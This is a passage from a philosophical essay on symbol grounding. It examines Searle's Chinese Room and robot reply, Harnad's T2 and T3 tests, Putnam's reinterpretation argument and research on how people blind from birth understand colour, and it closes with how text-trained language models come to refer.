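This example is a little unfair, because a person made the connection and a label doesn't do anything. A fairer example is a machine that photographs whatever comes down a conveyor belt and prints the right word. The machine connects hamburgers with 汉堡包 by itself, and may do so more reliably than we would. But if it can do nothing else, it can't answer questions such as whether people eat hamburgers or why a customer might refuse to pay for one. Its link to hamburgers is better than Putnam's link to elms, but Putnam knows that elms are trees, that they grow from seeds, and that someone who wants one should ask at a nursery. He understands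 "elm" better than the machine understands 汉堡包, if it understands it at all.

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015), the philosopher Vincent Müller argues that a symbol has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, and that nothing can succeed or fail without goals. A label also lacks goals, so if the crate turns out to contain lobsters, the mistake is the packer's. Goals are not enough by themselves, because plants have them but don't mean anything.

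Müller then divides the grounding problem in two. The easy problem is to explain what meaning enables people to do and to reproduce this in machines. The hard problem is to explain how anything physical gives rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding. He thinks only the easy problem is urgent, and that the hard one may not even make sense. If understanding a word just means knowing what it means, a link between word and thing, some general knowledge and a few goals might provide much of that understanding. Someone who also requires an experience of understanding, as Searle did in his later work, will think no number of links could be enough.

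### What people blind from birth know about colour

It is harder to say whether a link is necessary. We understand "seventeen" although nobody has ever perceived the number itself, only groups of seventeen things, such as chairs. We also understand "a billion billion", although nobody has counted that many of anything. Harnad could reply that large numbers are grounded indirectly, through definitions that lead back to counting on our fingers. A better test would be a word for something the speaker has never perceived but most other people have.

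In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke told a story about a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that nobody can learn a colour from words. Over the last few decades, psychologists have questioned blind people more extensively.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli in *Language and Experience* (1985). When an adult told her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. When told to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and she explored it thoroughly only when told she could look. She had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" as it applied to her, and she also understood that other people looked with their eyes.

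In *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (2019), Marina Bedny and her colleagues asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to judge how similar the verbs in about two thousand pairs were in meaning. Some verbs described seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and others described light, such as "shimmer". The two groups' judgements of the verbs about seeing were indistinguishable. Both groups knew, for instance, that a stare lasts longer than a glance. The blind participants agreed with each other about verbs of touch and sound more than the sighted participants did.

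In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to rank animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour, but their size rankings were not identical. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted people thought that elephants were larger than bears, but only sighted people thought that bears were larger than cows.

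The blind participants' answers suggested that they were reasoning about each animal from what kind it was and where it lived. For example, they judged that bats have a texture like other mammals' but a shape like birds'. This usually works, but not for colour, because knowing that something is a bear doesn't tell you whether it is brown or white. If they had learned about animals by remembering what others had told them, they should have done best on colour, because the sighted participants found it the easiest feature to put into words.

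Kim, Bedny and two other colleagues then looked at colour more closely in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas were yellow or that stop signs were red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The two groups also gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about objects that the researchers had invented. The blind participants knew more about why things have colours than about which things had which colours.

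Other studies have found similar results. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that people blind from birth generally know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age shared sighted people's odd belief that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

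So a person can understand a good deal about red without ever having seen it. Many of these participants probably understood "shimmer" better than Putnam understood "elm". But they could hear and touch, and they had spent their lives among sighted people who talked about what they saw. They knew what it is to perceive something, which must have helped them understand the idea of perceiving in another way. Their position is like that of an operator who has learned a few hundred Chinese words from pictures and the rest from a monolingual dictionary, whereas Harnad's first-language learner has only the dictionary.

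### A thinker with no senses at all

Nobody has studied a person with no senses. (Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could touch, taste and smell.) In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) thinks a person born without any senses would very likely never learn to think, but he asks whether anything, including a machine, could think without ever having had a sense.

To be fair to the other side, Chalmers defines sensing broadly. Input from the outside world, sensory experience, picture-like representation and a sense of one's own body all count. He calls a being that can think but has never had any of these a *pure thinker*. An early precursor is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, whom God creates in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he sees and touches nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed.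 The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

Chalmers imagines a machine that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that such a machine seems conceivable, and that we should treat what seems conceivable as possible unless we find a specific reason not to. He considers several possible reasons and rejects them.

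One argument that the link is needed starts from the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. Chalmers accepts this for the concept of red but not for the concept of two, and says the evidence from psychology supports him. Another argument comes from Putnam and Burge, who give good reasons to think that some thoughts, such as Oscar's thoughts about water, depend on the thinker's surroundings. They don't show that every thought does, and it is hard to see what would have to be different on Twin Earth for "two plus two is four" to mean something else there.

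According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about itself, about numbers, and about whether something was causing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and probably not "dance". It also could not think about Barack Obama, because it would have no connection with him. If it could send and receive text, however, it could read that Obama came from Hawaii and begin to think about him as we think about people in the news, because other speakers' use of his name would connect it to him. Text would help less with "red". The thinker would be like Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

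Chalmers's list of what a pure thinker could understand includes "not", "cause" and "object", which are very nearly the words that the picture dictionary could not illustrate. If he is right, the words at the centre of a dictionary like the operator's need not all get their meaning from the senses. But this does not explain how a thinker who had the idea of *not* would find out that 不 was the Chinese word for it.

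The weak point is the machine we are asked to imagine. A pocket calculator can display 2 when someone enters one plus one, but Searle would say that it doesn't judge anything. If we imagine that Chalmers's machine does judge, we already assume that its symbols mean something to it, which is what Searle doubts. Chalmers can reply that this doubt has nothing to do with the senses, and he says that he is rebutting only one argument against thinking machines. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the content of words is in whoever receives them and that the senses put it there.

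Chalmers's account of how text could connect a thinker to Obama is also disputed. He cites Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that a word's history can connect even a language model's output to the world. Ostertag (2025) replies to them in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. If so, a pure thinker with a text connection might need more than reading about Obama to think about him.

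An older objection concerns what a pure thinker could know about everything else. Chalmers says its thoughts would mostly be about structure: that some quantities, whatever they are, stand in such-and-such relations. Rothschild recounts in *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* that the mathematician Max Newman attacked a similar view of scientific knowledge in the 1920s. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged in any pattern. If all you know is that some relation arranges things in a certain pattern, you know little more than how many things there are. Chalmers's thinker knows more than this because it has the concept of a cause and can say that the relation is causal, but then something has to make its word "cause" stand for causes.

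### Swapping the hamburger, the plate and the table

Putnam later argued that relations among words can't determine what any of them stand for. A burnt hamburger on a plate on a table is enough to illustrate this. Each object has a name in Chinese, and we also need 焦 ("burnt") and 在…上 ("is directly on").

Every word could instead stand for something different. The name for the hamburger would stand for the plate, the name for the plate would stand for the table, and the name for the table would stand for the hamburger. What the other two words stand for would change to match.

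| Word | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 汉堡包 | the hamburger | the plate |
| 盘子 | the plate | the table |
| 桌子 | the table | the hamburger |
| 焦 | true of the hamburger | true of the plate |
| 在…上 | true of hamburger and plate, and of plate and table | true of plate and table, and of table and hamburger |

The sentence 汉堡包焦了 ("The hamburger is burnt") was true because 汉堡包 named the hamburger and 焦 was true of the hamburger. It is still true, because 汉堡包 now names the plate and 焦 is true of the plate. 汉堡包在盘子上 ("The hamburger is on the plate") is true in both columns, while 盘子焦了 ("The plate is burnt") and 桌子在汉堡包上 ("The table is on the hamburger") are false in both.

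This works for any number of objects. Write $r(n)$ for the referent of a name $n$, and $E$ for the set of things that a word like 焦 is true of. Let $\pi$ be a rule that moves every object to a new one, with no two going to the same place. If we move the referent and the whole set together, then

$$r(n) \in E \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \pi(r(n)) \in \pi(E).$$

The same holds for pairs of objects, and so for 在…上 ("on"). Adding "not", "and" or "everything" makes no difference, because the truth of the longer sentence depends on the truth of its parts and the set of objects is unchanged. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value even though the referent of every word has changed. In Putnam's own version, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), "A cat is on a mat" is reinterpreted so that it is about cherries and trees.

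The swap is a problem for Harnad's first-language learner, because even a text that included every truth about the hamburger, the plate and the table would fit both columns equally well. The philosopher Jody Azzouni similarly says that a fixed set of true sentences can do little by itself to determine what the words refer to. The swap also gives some support to Searle's point about the operator who treats the characters as chess moves, though the alternative reading here is far stranger than a game of chess.

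The obvious objection to the new interpretation is that nobody has a word for a relation that holds between this plate and this table, and between this table and this hamburger, but not between this hamburger and this plate. David Lewis took this objection seriously in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), arguing that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. If the learner may assume that 在…上 stands for a natural relation, the second column is no longer a plausible interpretation. But this is a further assumption about the world, which the learner can't get from the sentences alone.

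Another answer is that 汉堡包 refers to hamburgers because hamburgers, not plates, cause people to say it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam came to think that this doesn't help, because causality is just another relation that we could reinterpret. That would be a good reply to someone who tried to solve the problem by adding sentences about causes, but it is weaker against someone who says that a real causal connection, such as the operator touching a hamburger, fixes the referent whether or not anybody describes it.

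A few direct links between words and things would settle much of the rest. Suppose the learner can see the three objects, knows that each has one name, and knows which sentences are true. There are six ways to match the names with the objects. If someone points to the plate and says 盘子, two are left, and learning one more name leaves only one. But if the learner learns what 在…上 means by watching people put things on other things, this settles all three names at once, because only one matching makes the sentences about what is on what true.

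General words save even more effort when there are more objects. Twenty objects and twenty names can be matched in $20!$ ways, or about 2.4 billion billion. Pointing to one object and naming it divides this number by twenty. If ten of the objects are red, teaching the learner what 红 ("red") means divides it by 184,756, because the learner can then use the text to tell which names belong to red things. Quine's rabbit problem can still arise, since pointing to a red cup doesn't make it obvious that 红 is a colour. The learner also has to see the objects to use any of this.

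With a bilingual dictionary, the operator doesn't have to link words to things again for Chinese, because 汉堡包 stands for whatever "hamburger" stands for. If Putnam's swap had happened to English, so that "hamburger" stood for plates and "plate" for tables, the dictionary would carry the swap over into Chinese, and the operator would answer every question about the restaurant just as before.

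## Does putting the room inside a robot change the verdict?

Unlike the operator with the dictionary, a computer has no English to rely on, so it would have to link the word "hamburger" to actual hamburgers itself. In what Searle calls the robot reply, researchers at Yale, where Schank worked, suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, all controlled by the program, so that the robot could walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. According to the reply, this robot would really understand, although Schank's computer did not.

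### Searle's two answers

Searle first answers that the reply abandons strong AI. If a computer needs a camera and limbs to understand, running the right program isn't enough. Several of his critics, including Crane, agree. But someone can give up strong AI and still think a machine with a program and a body would understand, so Searle needs a second answer.

Searle puts the operator inside the robot, in place of the computer. The operator gets more Chinese symbols and more English rules for handling them. He doesn't know that some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, or that some of those he hands back drive the motors in its arms and legs. Bad theories of vision sometimes put a little man, called a homunculus, inside the head to watch the pictures that come in from the eyes. Playing the operator, Searle says he is the robot's homunculus, but "unlike the traditional homunculus, I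 don't know what's going on". He concludes that neither he nor the robot has any thoughts about the world, and that the robot is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

The words "unknown to me" matter more here than they did in the original room. There, telling the operator that the third batch of paper contained questions would not have revealed what any character meant. In the robot, an operator who learned that one symbol raises the right arm and another opens the hand would know what those two symbols do, which is nearly all there is to know about an instruction to a motor.

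Searle came close to granting this in 1980, when Dennett put a similar case to him. He agreed that if a rule tells the operator to pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain sign, the operator will soon guess what the sign means and will have taken a step towards understanding Chinese. He added that we could also describe the case so that the operator can't attach a meaning to anything. That is true, but then somebody has to hide from the operator what each symbol is connected to, and hiding this changes neither the connections nor what the robot does.

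### Digits on a tape and pictures on a screen

Suppose there are two copies of the robot, both sitting in restaurants, with the same program and an operator in each.

In the first robot, the camera's output reaches the operator as digits on a paper tape, much as in the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The operator uses the rule book to combine these digits with the incoming characters. At one number a second, processing ten seconds of hamburger footage at ten pictures a second would take about nine and a half years, so Searle has to imagine an operator who can keep up. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, agrees with him that slowness is no objection in principle. But however fast the operator works, the hamburger reaches them only as digits.

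The second robot has the same tape and rule book, but the operator's room also has a screen showing what the camera is pointing at. This operator can see what happens after each symbol goes out, such as the robot's hand closing on a bun, and after a few weeks will know a fair amount of Chinese, much like Crane's operator.

If each robot understood Chinese exactly when its operator did, the second robot would understand Chinese and the first would not. But no rule mentions the screen, and if the screen broke, the second robot would go on ordering lunch as before. It is hard to believe that a screen its program never uses could make a robot understand Chinese. So for at least one of the robots, the operator's understanding doesn't show whether the robot understands, and it isn't clear why we should rely on it for the other. The two cases differ only in whether the camera's signal also reaches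 the operator in a form that human eyes can use. Signals from our own eyes don't reach the brain as pictures on a screen either, and no brain cell knows that they come from an eye.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes other signs that the operator and the robot are not the same. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might answer that it sees an old friend. If someone telephones the operator and asks the same question in English, the operator might answer that he sees four walls and a lot of notebooks. And if the robot wrecks Tokyo while the operator follows the rules, unaware of what the robot is doing, the operator isn't guilty.

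With the screen, the operator can now say "a hamburger" down the telephone, so the two answers may agree. They still have different sources, so if the operator mistakes a fishcake for a hamburger, the robot may still correctly call it a fishcake.

Searle therefore needs a further argument to get from the operator's ignorance to the robot's, though none of this shows that either robot understands. In the original room, he supplied one by having the operator memorise the rule book, so that no other part of the system remained. He can't do the same with a robot, because the operator can't memorise its camera.

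### Is the operator the wrong kind of link?

Jerry Fodor was one of the main developers of the theory that thinking is computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought Searle was wrong about the robot. He argued that a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not one of those. On this view, Searle had shown at most that one strange kind of connection doesn't work, and was wrong to conclude that none would.

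Fodor conceded in 1980 that nobody knew what the right connections were, so his reply depended partly on work still to be done. He spent much of the next two decades trying to say what they must be. Searle answered that such connections would add nothing. Even if the room's symbol for egg foo yung were causally connected to egg foo yung, he said, the man would have no way of knowing this, so the symbol would remain a meaningless shape to him. That is a good point about the man, but Fodor had never said that the man would understand.

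Fodor's suspicion of the man is also questionable. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a disease destroys a neuron in the brain of a man called Otto, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that works by remote control. Whenever the neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light goes on in the Chinese Room, and Searle follows his rules and works switches that make it respond as the old one did. Neither he nor Otto knows about the arrangement. With only one neuron replaced, it would be odd to say that Otto no longer understands English. So a man in the middle of a causal chain doesn't necessarily spoil it, and we can't infer from his ignorance what Otto knows. (As the disease spreads and Searle takes over more neurons, it becomes less clear whether Otto still understands.) If Fodor was wrong about the man, Searle's position is weaker, because a robot could then understand even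 if the man operating it didn't.

In 1991 Fodor changed his answer, arguing in *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room* that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes what happens next, with nobody in between. Searle reads each symbol and then decides to obey a rule, so on this view he isn't running the program, and his experience shows nothing about a machine that does.

This objection would apply to the original room as well as the robot, and it resembles Hayes's complaint that the operator is only simulating a computer. Searle called it "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. On Fodor's account, he said, the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so, and Fodor gives no argument for this. Searle seems to have the stronger argument. During the Second World War, Turing wrote programs in English for clerks whose job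 title was "computer", and Fodor's definition seems to imply that the clerks never ran those programs. Fodor's first reply was more convincing because it claimed less.

### Who is supposed to understand?

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, thought that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. When he sits in the robot's head and reports that he doesn't understand Chinese, he is speaking as the robot's brain, or as part of it. But people understand Chinese, and their brains only make this possible. Expecting the robot's brain to understand is therefore a category mistake, because it applies to one kind of thing a description that fits only another. The course notes *boden bullet points* summarise her as holding that a brain does not have "full-blooded intentionality", although some of its cells do mechanical but fairly intelligent jobs, such as detecting edges.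 On this view, the operator's failure to recognise that the robot is looking at a hamburger doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding, any more than an edge detector's failure would.

Searle didn't accept that brains and people are so different. When Dennett remarked that he understood English and his brain didn't, Searle said this was like saying that he digested pizza and his stomach didn't. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that Searle had chosen his verb carefully. No part of Searle enjoys pizza, and it would be foolish to look for one that does. Someone who argues that a whole system doesn't understand Chinese because no part of it does makes the same error in the other direction.

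Understanding seems to be more like enjoying than digesting, so Boden and Dennett are probably right that the question is whether the whole robot understands, not whether the operator does. But the whole robot could still fail to understand, as a whole car does. Boden therefore also argues that Searle is wrong to treat programs as pure syntax. A program makes a machine do things, which gives it "a toehold in semantics", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes her. She thinks learning a language means setting up the relevant causal connections between words and the world, so a robot might have the causal powers it needs to refer to a hamburger. A toehold is a suitably modest claim, because the signal that opens an automatic door also makes something happen, presumably without the door understanding the word "open".

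Georges Rey combined the robot reply with the systems reply in *What's really going on in Searle's "Chinese room"* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he pointed out that a system that only exchanges slips of paper from inside a room is not equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who also perceives and acts. Someone who identifies minds by how they work therefore doesn't have to say that such a room has a mind.

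In 2002 Rey described the kind of system he did have in mind. It perceives its surroundings, draws conclusions from what it perceives, and makes decisions based on its goals. It uses Chinese by converting sentences to and from its own internal representations, which can be true or false. This is very different from a rule book that pairs each remark with a reply. Rey thinks that to explain why the system asked for a hamburger, we would have to mention what it wanted and what it believed was on the menu, just as we would for a Chinese customer.

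In 1980, Searle considered a similar combination, a robot with a simulated human brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we found out that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". We think dogs and apes have minds because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and because their eyes and noses show they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Discovering the program would remove both reasons in the robot's case, since the program explains the behaviour and doesn't depend on any particular stuff.

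But one explanation of behaviour doesn't always rule out another. A complete account of somebody's neurons would explain why their arm reached for a menu, but we wouldn't conclude that they weren't hungry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar argument against Searle, noting that a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing by themselves. Searle can reply that we already know people have minds, and don't know this of robots. That is fair, but then our reaction to the man in the robot's head adds little to what we believed before we looked inside.

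### Harnad's argument about sensors

Harnad agrees with Searle about the room but not about the robot. In September 1986, after a year of giving talks on this, he posted a summary, *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories*, to an online discussion group and invited anyone to refute it. He complained there that earlier versions of the robot reply had added a body as an arbitrary extra requirement, and he wanted a reason why the body should matter.

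His reason depends on the difference between two tests. T2, Turing's original test, requires a machine to be as good as a human pen-pal, able to write about anything to anyone for a lifetime. T3 requires a robot that can do everything a person can do in the world, including recognising, handling and describing things, so that people can't tell its abilities from ours. Harnad illustrates the levels with an artificial duck. At the second level it only has to quack like a duck, at the third it also has to waddle and swim like one, and at the fourth it has to be the same inside as well. For people, the fourth level, T4, extends to the neurons and molecules. Programs that do a fragment of what we do, such as Schank's, don't reach T2. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad calls such fragments "toy" functions and labels them t1.

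He sets out the argument most fully in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). It runs roughly as follows.

1. If understanding is only a matter of running the right program, then everything that runs the program understands, whatever it is made of.
2. A person can run any program. Normally we can't find out from the inside whether something else has a mind, but here we can, by running its program ourselves. Harnad calls this Searle's periscope. Searle looks through it and finds no understanding of Chinese, so a computer that passes T2 doesn't understand Chinese just by running its program.
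3. A robot that passes T3 needs transducers, devices that turn one physical quantity into another, such as light into an electrical signal. This is not computation. A simulated furnace doesn't heat anything, and a simulated camera doesn't take in any light.
4. To be the whole robot, Searle would have to do this part of its work too. If he only uses the output of the robot's sensors, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so it is no surprise that he doesn't see. If he takes over from the sensors and looks at the hamburger himself, he sees it.
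5. In neither case can he report that he did everything the robot does and saw nothing.

The argument shows only that Searle's way of finding out whether a system understands works for a computer that passes T2 and fails for a robot that passes T3. It doesn't show that the robot sees or understands anything. Harnad says the systems reply would be "perfectly correct" when Searle receives only the sensors' output, though he rejects it for the original room, where the operator can memorise the whole system.

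Harnad's example is about seeing, which he treats as another version of the question of whether the robot has a mind. The example applies less well to understanding Chinese. Someone who looks at a hamburger sees it immediately, but learns what 汉堡包 means only after some time and with the help of a human brain. So for understanding, Harnad has to rely mainly on the other possibility, that the operator is only part of the robot.

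The operator with the screen fits neither of his two possibilities very well. This operator receives the output of the robot's sensors and also sees the hamburger. But the camera still does the robot's sensing, and the operator watches the screen with eyes that the robot doesn't have. The operator therefore does less than the whole robot in one respect and more in another, and is no better able than the operator with the tape to say whether the robot understands.

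### A blind operator and a bank door

Searle replied in *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993) by imagining himself in the head of a very large robot whose sensors turn light into Chinese symbols. He processes these by the rules and sends symbols to a loudspeaker, which announces in Chinese, "I just saw a big fat Buddha." But Searle saw nothing, and he thinks it is clear that the robot didn't either.

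So far this is the same robot as before, and Harnad can object that Searle has left out the sensors, so Searle adds them. Suppose he is totally blind because the part of his brain that handles vision is damaged, but the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work. The robot can use those cells as its sensors. Searle is now doing both the sensing and the computing, and he still doesn't see. If Harnad objects that this is still not the whole system, Searle says, Harnad's position threatens to become trivial, because anything exactly like Searle in every respect would have a brain like his and so could of course see and understand.

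This is the best objection to the transducer argument. Harnad had said that an operator who took over the robot's sensing would see, but the blind operator takes it over without seeing. Harnad can still answer this objection if a robot that passes T3 would need much more than sensors attached to a computer, and he thinks it would. In *Harnad responds*, he cites evidence that a large part of the nervous system is devoted to sensing, moving, and internal copies of sensory input that keep some of its physical form. If T3 requires machinery like that throughout, the blind operator leaves out an important part of the robot.

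But nobody knows whether T3 does require it. Suppose a digital camera, some motors and a very good program are enough. Then the operator with the tape would leave out only the conversion of light into numbers, which is hardly more than the sensor on an automatic bank door does. Harnad's argument would still apply, since that operator would not be the whole robot. Yet it would be strange if such a simple step made the difference between a machine that understands Chinese and one that doesn't.

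Harnad saw this problem and wrote in 1991 that sensing "may not be trivial", because a robot might have to build its symbols up from what it senses, so that sensing affects the entire system. He was more cautious in 1986, when he wrote that if the surfaces where the robot meets the world can't be purely symbolic, there is no reason why everything in between has to be, which leaves open the possibility that it is.

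Suppose someone disconnected the camera and played the computer a recording of the same digits. If the robot's own movements don't change what it should be seeing, everything inside the computer would happen exactly as before. Followers of Putnam and Burge can reasonably say that the source of the digits matters, because it helps determine which hamburger, if any, the robot's symbols are about. But it is less plausible that the robot stops understanding Chinese when the recording starts and understands it again when the recording ends.

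### Is sensing a kind of computation?

The philosopher Eric Dietrich attacks an earlier step by arguing, in *The Ubiquity of Computation*, that every process is a computation, including the conversion of light into signals. We can't measure anything with unlimited precision, because beyond a certain point measuring a system disturbs it. So we can describe only countably many of its states, which means we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dietrich concludes that some program completely describes what the system does. If he is right, sensors are no exception, and Harnad has ruled computers out only by defining computation as shuffling shapes.

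The mathematics has a gap, because a numbered list of states doesn't guarantee that a program can work out which state follows which. For example, we can number all possible computer programs, but Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program on the list, whether it will eventually stop. Dietrich says that his view of the mind would be false if thinking involved solving this problem, so he needs an additional reason to think that no physical process solves it.

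Even without the gap, Dietrich's conclusion wouldn't answer Harnad. If a program described a camera completely, the operator could carry it out by hand without converting the light from the hamburger into anything. Dietrich replies that if thinking is computation, simulating thinking is the same as thinking. He may be right, but a camera doesn't think, and Harnad needs the distinction between simulation and the real thing only for the camera.

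### What passing T3 would prove

Larry Hauser's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993) finds a conflict in Harnad's position. Harnad says that our only evidence of consciousness is our own private experience, so no behaviour makes it even probable that something else thinks. But then it is hard to see why he wants a more demanding test, one that requires physical skills as well as writing. If writing excellent letters is no evidence of a mind, being able to make a sandwich as well would not be evidence either.

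Harnad answers by comparing someone who models only part of what people do to a physicist who proposes laws of motion for only some motions of some objects. Any number of wrong laws would fit. The more a model has to do, the fewer ways there are of doing it, so a robot that can do everything we can is more likely to work as we do. He also suspects that no machine could pass T2 without the abilities that T3 tests, because a machine without them would have to talk about things it had never encountered. These arguments give researchers a reason to build robots, but much less reason to say that a robot that passes T3 understands.

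The computer scientist Michael Dyer challenges Harnad's position on T2. He revived the idea that an operator who has memorised the program could have a second mind in his head. If that is possible, the periscope doesn't work even for T2, and a computer might understand Chinese without a body.

In his reply to Dyer, Harnad argues that manipulating symbols isn't enough for a mind, however well the symbols can be interpreted. But he can't prove that the second mind doesn't exist. Dyer and Harnad therefore agree that Searle's report from inside the robot settles nothing, but they disagree about whether his report from inside the room settles anything.

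### What is still missing

Suppose somebody builds a robot that passes T3. It picks out hamburgers and complains in Chinese when they are burnt, using its own connections between symbols and things, so nobody has to interpret its symbols for it. Harnad would say that its words are grounded, but he does not say that it therefore knows what they mean.

Harnad maintains in *Harnad responds* that the only real meaning is the kind our thoughts have when we think them. There is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat, and for Harnad this feeling is what makes the thought mean anything. Everything else has derived meaning, like the words in a book. A grounded robot does better than a book, because it acts on its symbols just as their interpretation would lead us to expect. Harnad asks whether this gives the symbols meaning of their own or only a stronger form of derived meaning,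 and thinks that neither experiment nor logic can decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote in 2012 that Searle's argument shows a robot with grounded symbols would still lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

This is a stricter standard than knowing what words and sentences mean, unless knowing what they mean always involves a feeling. Harnad thinks Searle's argument depends on the stricter standard. We trust the operator's report of not understanding Chinese because people can notice whether they understand. If understanding could be completely unconscious, the operator might understand Chinese without knowing it. But the same standard makes it hard to find out whether a robot understands, because a robot that feels nothing could behave exactly like one that feels as we do. On Harnad's view, we could not tell them apart by any observation.

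Searle also thinks that something is missing, but he is more optimistic about supplying it. Since he counts brains as thinking machines, he expects that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. It would need the brain's causal powers, by which he means whatever in brains produces understanding. He sees no logical reason why silicon chips, or even beer cans, couldn't produce the same effects, though he expects thinking to depend on its material about as much as digestion does. An aeroplane doesn't need feathers, but like a bird it must overcome gravity, which a simulation of a bird doesn't do.

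Boden objects that brain tissue seems more suitable for understanding than metal and silicon only because we are used to the idea. Before scientists understood photosynthesis, it wouldn't have been obvious which substances could do that. Harnad asks how we can identify which of the brain's powers matter, since Searle admits that many facts about the brain won't. He suggests building something that can do everything we do and finding out what it needed. Searle thinks behaviour can't settle the matter, but he has no other method to offer, because he admits he doesn't know how brains produce understanding.

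That admission makes it hard for Searle to be so sure about the robot. His argument shows that a program doesn't guarantee the brain's causal powers, and he says himself that whether a particular machine has them is an empirical question. The robot is a physical thing, with sensors, motors and wiring as well as a program. Searle can say that none of these parts has been shown to produce understanding, but his argument doesn't justify his claim that the robot has no thoughts at all.

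## Do today's language models and robots have the link the operator lacked?

When Searle answered the robot reply in 1980, the robot was imaginary. Laboratories now build robots that follow spoken instructions, and the models that control them were developed from language models that learned from text alone. A robot's ability to use words still comes largely from that text, so this section starts with language models.

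### What enters a text model

Before text reaches a text model, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. "Hamburger" might become 48,211, a number as arbitrary as the squiggles the operator handles.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes the next steps. The model swaps each number for a vector, a long list of values that training will adjust. Layers of arithmetic then change the vectors in light of one another, so that "play" has one vector in a sentence about children and another in a sentence about the theatre. At the end, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text, with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, is the product of these predictions:

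$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the computer then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it uses in its arithmetic) to make the right token a little more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A text model has no contact with hamburgers, but the people who wrote its training text do, and so do the people who later judge its answers. Philosophers who think that a text model's words are about things rely on one group's contact with those things or the other's.

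### Words with a history

According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's input is more than bare marks because the people who wrote it used the words to refer to things. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happened to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, since the ant has no connection with him. A model that writes "hamburger" is different because it writes the word as a result of people using it for hamburgers.

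Steffen Koch makes a more detailed case for names and some related words. He thinks a model can pick them up from its training text and pass them on, much as speakers do in Kripke's chains of communication. Others reply that the model lacks the necessary intentions, or that a word's history doesn't determine what it refers to.

The characters in Searle's room also have a history and referents, so Mandelkern and Linzen, even if they are right, haven't found what the operator lacked. A model's word "hamburger" could therefore refer to hamburgers without the model understanding the word any better than the operator understands 汉堡包.

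Rhee accepts that words can inherit reference but asks how this guides what a model does. On Rhee's account, referring to Paris is more like having a set of abilities than attaching a label. A person who can refer to Paris can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, explain how Paris relates to other places, and return to the subject later. Rhee calls this set of abilities a referential profile. Training spreads something similar across a model's weights, and the surrounding text determines which parts of it become active.

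There is some evidence that language models have this link. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of their models that appeared when the model received pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text in any of several languages that mentioned it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything.

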